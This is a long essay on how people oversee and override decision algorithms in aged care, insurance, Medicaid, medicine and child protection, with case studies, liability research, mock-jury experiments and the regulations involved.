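When the budget is fixed, raising one person's funding leaves less for people who are still waiting. Suppose the government has A$30 million for 1,000 people, an average of A$30,000 each. If assessors raise 200 of those packages by A$10,000 each, the extra A$2 million would have paid for about 67 average packages. More than 106,000 Australians were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. An assessor visiting someone at home can see how much that person needs but can't see the people waiting, so it is much easier for her to be generous to the person she is assessing.

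A formula's mistakes can also be corrected for everyone at once. The Greens say the algorithm leaves people with motor neurone disease without enough support. If so, changing the formula would help all of them, including those whose assessors would not have noticed the problem or been willing to override the output.

This is a serious argument, and anyone who wants to restore the override should be able to say which of these drawbacks they accept. Its weakest point is that the formula treats people alike when they give the same answers, which is unfair if only one of them has a decisive problem that the form doesn't ask about. Correcting the formula is also slow. Many people with motor neurone disease die within two or three years of diagnosis, so a review due in 2027 may come too late for those assessed in 2025.

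Rebekha Sharkie, a crossbench MP, told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, according to HeadTopics. Rae blamed providers' limited capacity. If he is right, carers' time is scarcer than money, and an override for one person could mean a longer wait for another even when money is available.

### Changing the answers

An assessor who can't change the result may be tempted to change what she enters. Suppose the form asks whether Mr Hall can wash himself "without help", "with some help" or "not at all". The assessor chooses "with some help" and the program returns level 3, but she is convinced he needs level 4. If she goes back and selects "not at all", the program may return level 4.

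This needn't be dishonest. Mr Hall manages with Jean on Sundays and apparently not at all on the other six days, so either answer is defensible. The department may encourage such second thoughts. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department attributed incorrect results to what assessors had entered. An assessor who takes that seriously will check her answers when a result surprises her, and may stop once the result looks right.

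No published evidence shows that Australian assessors are changing answers to get a higher level. Their many complaints suggest that plenty of them don't, since an assessor who had got the higher level this way would have no reason to complain. The nearest evidence comes from child protection in Queensland, where Philip Gillingham and Cathy Humphreys observed workers who had to use structured decision tools. They reported in 2010 that the workers often made the decision first and then completed the tool to match it.

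If many assessors did this, they would undo much of the consistency the lock is meant to provide. Suppose the formula gives level 3 to 100 people like Mr Hall who need level 4, and 40 of their assessors change an answer to get them level 4. The other 60 people stay at level 3, so the level each person gets depends on who visited them. The records would show 40 very frail people and 60 less frail ones, all apparently at the correct level. If the 40 assessors had been able to override the result instead, the records would show 100 similar people and 40 objections to the same result, and the department could see that something was wrong with the formula.

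### A one per cent target

In the United States, a dispute over an algorithm called nH Predict concerns staff who had formal power to depart from its output. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the public health cover for older Americans. They pay for rehabilitation in a nursing home after a hospital stay, and have to decide when to stop paying. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, used nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need rehabilitation by comparing her with about six million other patients in a database.

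In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT, using internal documents and accounts from former employees, that managers had set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length the tool predicted. Managers later tightened the target to 1%. Employees who missed it risked discipline or dismissal.

This leaves little room to depart from the predictions. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, and the target applies to her whole caseload. The predictions add up to 1,000 days, so 1% allows her ten extra days. She can keep two patients five days longer than predicted. To do the same for a third, she has to miss her target or send someone else home earlier than predicted, even if she is free to override any single prediction.

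The families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota the same month. They allege that the insurer stopped paying for 91-year-old Gene Lokken's care after 19 days of therapy for a broken leg and ankle, and that his family then paid for it themselves. They also allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, on the grounds that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. The reversal rate is a poor estimate of the error rate because, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If patients appealed 20 of 10,000 denials and won 18, this would show that 18 denials were wrong but would show very little about the other 9,980.

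UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff and families plan care, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plaintiffs argue that the plan's documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. The case then moved on to the exchange of evidence. The ruling did not decide whether the insurer had let an algorithm make decisions or whether any patient had been wrongly denied care.

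A Senate subcommittee found in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures cover requests to begin care, whereas nH Predict mainly concerns when to end it, and they don't show that the algorithm caused the rise.

Medicare's rules already protect formal discretion. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers they may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but can't end care based on that prediction alone. A case manager with a 1% target could comply by adding a sentence about the patient's condition to every decision, so the guidance would protect patients only if someone also reviewed the targets.

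### Arkansas

The Arkansas Department of Human Services gave its staff less freedom than naviHealth did. The state uses Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, to pay for carers to visit disabled and older people at home. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of care that person should get. From January 2016, the nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm used the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

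Colin Lecher described the effects in The Verge in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and use the toilet, had been getting 56 hours of care a week until the algorithm cut this to 32. The state's defence was much like Australia's. It argued that nurses had been inconsistent and that a formula would treat people with the same needs equally.

Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer for people who had lost hours, told Lecher that the same people got very different scores from one assessment to the next although their condition hadn't changed. In one case, an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because he was an amputee. The assessment answers were therefore still quite inconsistent after nurses lost their discretion over hours. The litigation also revealed that the program failed to account properly for diabetes and miscalculated the hours of people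 with cerebral palsy. Nurses couldn't change the result, and they had no routine way to report that a whole group of patients was getting too few hours.

In May 2018, state judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm because officials had adopted it without properly notifying the public and inviting comments. A federal judge had already found, in a separate case, that the state's notices to people who lost care hours were inadequate. Neither judge found that formulas allocate care worse than nurses do, or that the law requires an override. In 2019, the state replaced the algorithm with another assessment and a standard time for each care task.

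### Which override rule?

| | Could staff change the result? | Main limit in practice | How problems came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, since 2025 | Not for ongoing home care | Rules, and contract monitoring of overrides | Complaints, reviews, the Ombudsman |
| nH Predict | Yes | Targets for length of stay, according to STAT | Appeals, journalists, a lawsuit |
| Arkansas, 2016–2018 | No | Nurses controlled only the answers | Lawsuits |

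A ban on overrides is reasonable when the rule measures exactly what matters, such as whether someone has reached a pension age of 67. But no form can ask about everything that affects a person's need for home care. Australia and Arkansas both treated the answers to a form as a complete measure of that need.

Professionals who can override a result without giving a reason tend to do so too often, and in home care nearly all their overrides would raise the funding. The Senate's bill targets results that are too low, so it would push spending up. Anderson's "best interests" test could be almost as generous, since more help is in nearly everyone's interests. Whoever adopts either would have to budget for higher average costs or accept a longer queue.

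The Australian government has chosen to require review before an override takes effect. This can work when the reviewer is close by, as supervisors are at the Pittsburgh hotline. It needn't be expensive either. If assessors disputed 5% of 200,000 results a year and each took two hours to review, the work would occupy about 12 full-time staff. The bigger difficulties are delay and the restriction to exceptional circumstances, which could exclude people with a common combination of problems that the algorithm underrates.

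The cases give most support to a reasoned override, in which the assessor changes the result at once and records the fact that the algorithm left out or handled wrongly. Someone independent later checks a sample, which should include results that nobody overrode, since an assessor who accepts everything can also be wrong. In Arkansas, the coding error might have been exposed without a lawsuit if a few dozen nurses had entered "cerebral palsy" as their reason for an override. In Australia, the software already has a prompt for a reason, so the department could start collecting this information with little new technology once the law allowed it.

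This judgement rests on three disputes, not a comparison. Formulas that work well without an override rarely end up in court or before an ombudsman, so the cases probably make locked results look worse than they are on average. Being allowed to override a result with reasons would also be of little use to a case manager with a 1% override target. Managers need to look at override rates, because an organisation that changes 40% of results may have a problem with its assessors or with the formula. But if they turn the rate into a target for each employee, staff will learn to stop disagreeing, and the low override rate will look like evidence that the formula is right.

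## Who answers for the decision

A professional who is free to override a model still has to consider what will happen to her if the override goes wrong. Following the model isn't always safe for her either. Suppose a sepsis alert appears for the 71-year-old woman on the surgical ward and the doctor gives antibiotics, but the patient is bleeding internally. Four hours pass before anyone orders a transfusion, and the patient dies.

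### Cause, accountability and liability

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the outcome. The doctor contributed by not ordering a haemoglobin test. Other contributors were the developers who trained the model, the committee that set the alert threshold and the manager who left one doctor covering several wards.

*Professional accountability* is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to an employer, a regulator or the family. The doctor has this duty because she made the decision and belongs to a regulated profession. It doesn't depend on harm, since a regulator can discipline a doctor who never examines her patients even if they all recover.

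*Legal liability* is an obligation to compensate the injured person. In both the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). If the woman would have died even with an immediate transfusion, the doctor may have breached the duty of care without being liable for the death. The person at fault often isn't the one who pays. In England, for instance, the hospital trust normally pays for its doctors' negligence.

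A developer can contribute to a death without answering for it in either of the other two ways. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of legal and ethical frameworks, explains that traditional doctrine places liability on clinicians and that an opaque model makes it hard to establish what caused an error. A family's lawyer can examine the doctor's notes much more easily than the workings of a neural network.

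*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed for a system's failure even though she had little control over the system. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because she protects the system's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and the operators relied on a gauge that misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters for weeks. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to accounts that consider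 only their part in it.

The concept therefore doesn't excuse everyone who works with a faulty machine. The doctor on the ward could have ordered a cheap, quick test. To judge her fairly, investigators have to ask what she could see, how much time she had and what she could change. Australia's aged-care assessors fit Elish's description better, because they can't change the algorithm's result, yet the department has attributed wrong results to the answers they entered.

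### Followed or departed, right or wrong

Colleagues and courts usually know what happened to the patient but not what would have happened if the professional had decided differently. Her position depends on whether she followed the model's output and how the case turned out.

| | It turned out well | It turned out badly |
|---|---|---|
| She followed the output | Nobody asks about the decision | She can point to the output, but may have to explain why she didn't check it |
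| She departed from it | She may get no credit, because nobody can tell what the output would have led to | The record contains a warning and her decision to disregard it |

Both cases in the right-hand column can bring blame, but the lower one looks worse. Even a sensible override can end up there. If a doctor overrides a model only when she has an 80% chance of being right, one in five of her overrides will still be wrong, and people will investigate those.

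Suppose that wrongly following a model's output and wrongly overriding it are equally bad for the patient, but the doctor expects three times as much blame for wrongly overriding it. She does best for the patient by overriding whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right, but she minimises her expected blame by overriding only when she is more than 75% sure it is wrong. When she is between 50% and 75% sure, she protects herself by following advice she thinks is probably mistaken.

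The clinician can also protect herself by documenting her decision. A note such as "The bright area is calcium, unchanged since the 2022 scan" gives a reason that a colleague can check. She could instead paste "AI output reviewed and clinical judgement applied" into every report, but that gives no reason and doesn't show whether she looked at the output. A hospital that requires a note for each override may get either kind, so it has to read some of the notes to find out which.

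### A missed bleed in front of mock jurors

In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment on how potential jurors might judge a radiologist in these cases. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing him for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met his duty of care. The table shows the share who said he had not.

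| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| He used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its positive findings are false | 49% | 73% |

Radiologists fared clearly worse when they missed something that the AI found. Agreeing with the AI gave them no detectable protection compared with using no AI. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing an abnormality the AI has found "could be worse for them" than missing it without AI.

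Information about error rates helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, but the smaller differences in the cancer case could be due to chance. Jurors can reasonably consider this information, since ignoring a tool's finding is easier to defend if half of such findings are false. A hospital that measures its tool's error rates may therefore protect its staff as well as its patients.

Every participant read about a missed disease, and fear of a lawsuit over one favours agreeing with the software only when it has marked something. If the software marks a bleed that the radiologist doesn't see, she is safer from such a lawsuit if she reports it. She is also safer reporting a bleed she suspects when the software has marked nothing, although she is then disagreeing with it. This pushes radiologists to report more abnormalities, which means extra scans and biopsies for healthy people.

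Some radiologists seem to resist that pressure. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 respondents agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But a radiologist who distrusts a finding may still report it to be safe. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could later find them. It also cites a survey in which over 52% of breast-imaging specialists reported that fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress.

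Bernstein's team followed this up in 2026 with nearly 300 mock jurors and another missed brain bleed, as Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports. This time the AI had found the bleed, and the researchers varied how the radiologist read the scan. About 75% of mock jurors thought he had failed in his duty if he read it once, with the AI's result available, compared with 53% if he read it both before and after seeing the result. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

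This gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists judge a scan before seeing the output, which may also help radiologists keep an independent view. But the second look did not help the patient in the story. If jurors reward the appearance of care, hospitals may adopt the cheapest routine that looks careful.

### Five times the usual dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, examined a treatment decision rather than a missed diagnosis. Legal scholars had warned that doctors would be reluctant to follow an AI system's personalised advice because the law favours standard care. In the study, a representative sample of American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 milligrams every three weeks) or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 milligrams. The doctor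 accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Higher ratings suggest less risk of liability. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

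| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| High dose | High dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| High dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | High dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Americans surveyed in 2020 judged a doctor least reasonable when she rejected an AI's recommendation to give standard care. When the AI recommended five times the usual dose, they thought it slightly more reasonable to follow that advice than to give the usual dose.

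Tacconelli and colleagues describe the 2023 American results as a replication, and the ratings fall in the same order, but the effect was much smaller. Following the AI raised the average rating by 1.22 points at either dose in 2020 and by only 0.42 in 2023. The clearest result among the 248 German doctors, from four academic hospitals, was again that they judged rejecting standard advice less reasonable than accepting it.

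### From a survey to a courtroom

These ratings and votes, including the 73% in the brain-bleed experiment, are poor predictions of how often real doctors would lose. Without any AI, 56% and 65% of Bernstein's participants sided against the radiologist, whereas American juries find for the doctor in most malpractice trials. The comparison is imperfect because the cases that reach a jury aren't typical; the two sides tend to settle the clearest ones first.

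The differences between versions of a story are more informative, since random assignment ensures that only the story differs. A court trial could still enlarge or erase these differences, because jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case, while the participants read a short text and answered alone. For example, an expert might persuade a jury that the software raises too many false alarms for anyone to act on each one. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are not yet enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to compare with their results.

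The experiments also present cases in which harm has already happened. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's total risk of liability depends on how likely harm is. If she is confident that a recommended dose will injure her patient, she has a legal reason to reject it as well as an ethical one.

Verdicts in mock-jury experiments can influence practice before any court reaches a similar decision. Most claims settle, and lawyers negotiate based on what they think a jury would decide. A hospital's insurer might read about these experiments and recommend that staff never dismiss an AI finding without a second opinion.

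### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on the developers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

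These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act as passed in 2024 put many medical devices in the second group.

Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, so it would cover a tool that assessed Mr Hall for publicly funded home care if he lived in Dublin. It doesn't name child-protection screening. The Act exempts some tools that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, so Article 14 might not apply to the note-taking software that turned "when Jean's here" into "family support in place", even though its output could determine how much care Mr Hall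 gets.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software and not the doctor's use of it. Under federal law, decision-support software for clinicians isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations;
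- it is intended to let her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It still considers clinicians unlikely to have time for an independent review when a decision is urgent.

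The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, whether or not they do it. A developer can satisfy it by displaying the guideline and blood results behind a recommendation, even if the doctor never looks at them. In effect, the law lets the doctor's review replace the agency's, without evidence that the doctor's review takes place.

Social workers in England answer to Social Work England, which writes rules for them but not for the software they use. Its *Professional standards guidance* (2020) expects them to apply professional judgement to the evidence, discuss decisions with others to test their assumptions, and keep accurate, objective records. It also expects them to put people's best interests first when using technology. The regulator's *Professional standards* forbid them to falsify records. A social worker who overlooks an invented sentence in an AI draft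 has presumably not falsified anything, but she has failed to keep an accurate record.

The guidance predates these tools. Social Work England, the regulator, reports that research it commissioned in 2025 found it isn't always clear whether the social worker, her manager or the software's maker is accountable for an AI output. The research also found that 86% of social workers who had graduated in the past five years had received no specific preparation for using AI. The researchers advised the regulator to consider updating its standards. *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice*, also from Social Work England, describes a discussion event where some participants worried that prescriptive guidance would soon be out of date and would weaken the principle that social workers answer for their own use of AI. But a social worker can hardly answer for her use of a tool if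 nobody has told her how to check it.

### Does human oversight protect anyone?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Because the policies rely on a person to catch errors, they make it acceptable for agencies to adopt flawed tools. When a tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

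People can sometimes oversee algorithms, mainly when they have information the model lacks. The Pittsburgh call screeners partly made up for miscalculated scores, and Colorado's child-protection teams made good use of a score they were free to disregard. But experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions, and heat maps did not reliably help clinicians notice a biased model. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the draft AI Act, also cites an online experiment whose participants couldn't identify or improve incorrect recommendations. A rule that only requires a human in the loop doesn't ensure that the person has information the model lacks.

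Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise flawed tools is harder to test. Reading 41 policies can show what governments assume, but not whether agencies would have rejected the tools without those policies. Some organisations do defend a tool by saying that people make the decisions, as UnitedHealth has done with nH Predict. Australia fits the claim less well, because its government adopted an aged-care algorithm and then removed the human check. Agencies evidently don't always need to promise oversight to introduce a tool that people distrust.

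The claim about blame fits Elish's account, and Bernstein's experiments suggest how such blame might arise in medicine, but neither shows that oversight rules cause it. Doctors were answerable for their decisions long before these rules existed, and a family could still sue a doctor who used a tool even if the doctor had no duty to oversee it.

One could reply to Green that agencies can test oversight before they rely on it and pay for the time it takes. His own proposal is close to this. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review before adoption. Walter similarly recommends using human oversight only where it has proved effective for the case in question.

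To test whether radiologists can catch a model's errors, a hospital could take 400 old scans with confirmed diagnoses, attach wrong outputs to 40 of them and correct ones to the rest, and give radiologists their usual few minutes for each. It would then count how many wrong outputs they caught and how many correct ones they rejected. If they caught 10 of the 40, the hospital could repeat the test with more time per scan. If they then caught 30, it could estimate how much staff time effective checking needs. No improvement would suggest that the radiologists lack the information to catch the remaining errors, however long they look.

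People who review automated decisions often lack the time to check them properly. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green points out that these reviewers have many cases and tight schedules. Ten extra minutes of checking for each of the Pittsburgh hotline's 80 daily decisions would take more than 13 hours of staff time a day. An agency can't rely on this checking unless it pays for those hours.

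A test before deployment can overstate how carefully staff will check a model's outputs at work. People who know that a tenth of the outputs are wrong will look harder than people who see one error a month, and staff may become less careful over the years. Airports deal with this by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners watch during ordinary shifts. A hospital shouldn't send staff to treat imaginary patients, but it could add old scans to radiologists' worklists and tell them immediately after they read each one that it was a test.

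Child protection is harder, because for many families nobody ever learns the right answer. An agency could plant arithmetical errors like those in the Pittsburgh fault and see whether screeners notice, but it couldn't use this test for a correctly calculated score that is wrong about a particular child. Oversight of those scores would have to rely on other safeguards, such as audits across many families and a way for parents to challenge a decision.

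If staff fail the test even with enough time, the agency might redesign the tool, use it for a different decision or not use it at all. In a few tasks, it might find that the model does better without staff checking it. The agency could still keep both the tool and the worker who checks it, since the worker also listens to the family and explains the decision. But it would then know that the worker can't catch the tool's errors, so the agency should answer for them.
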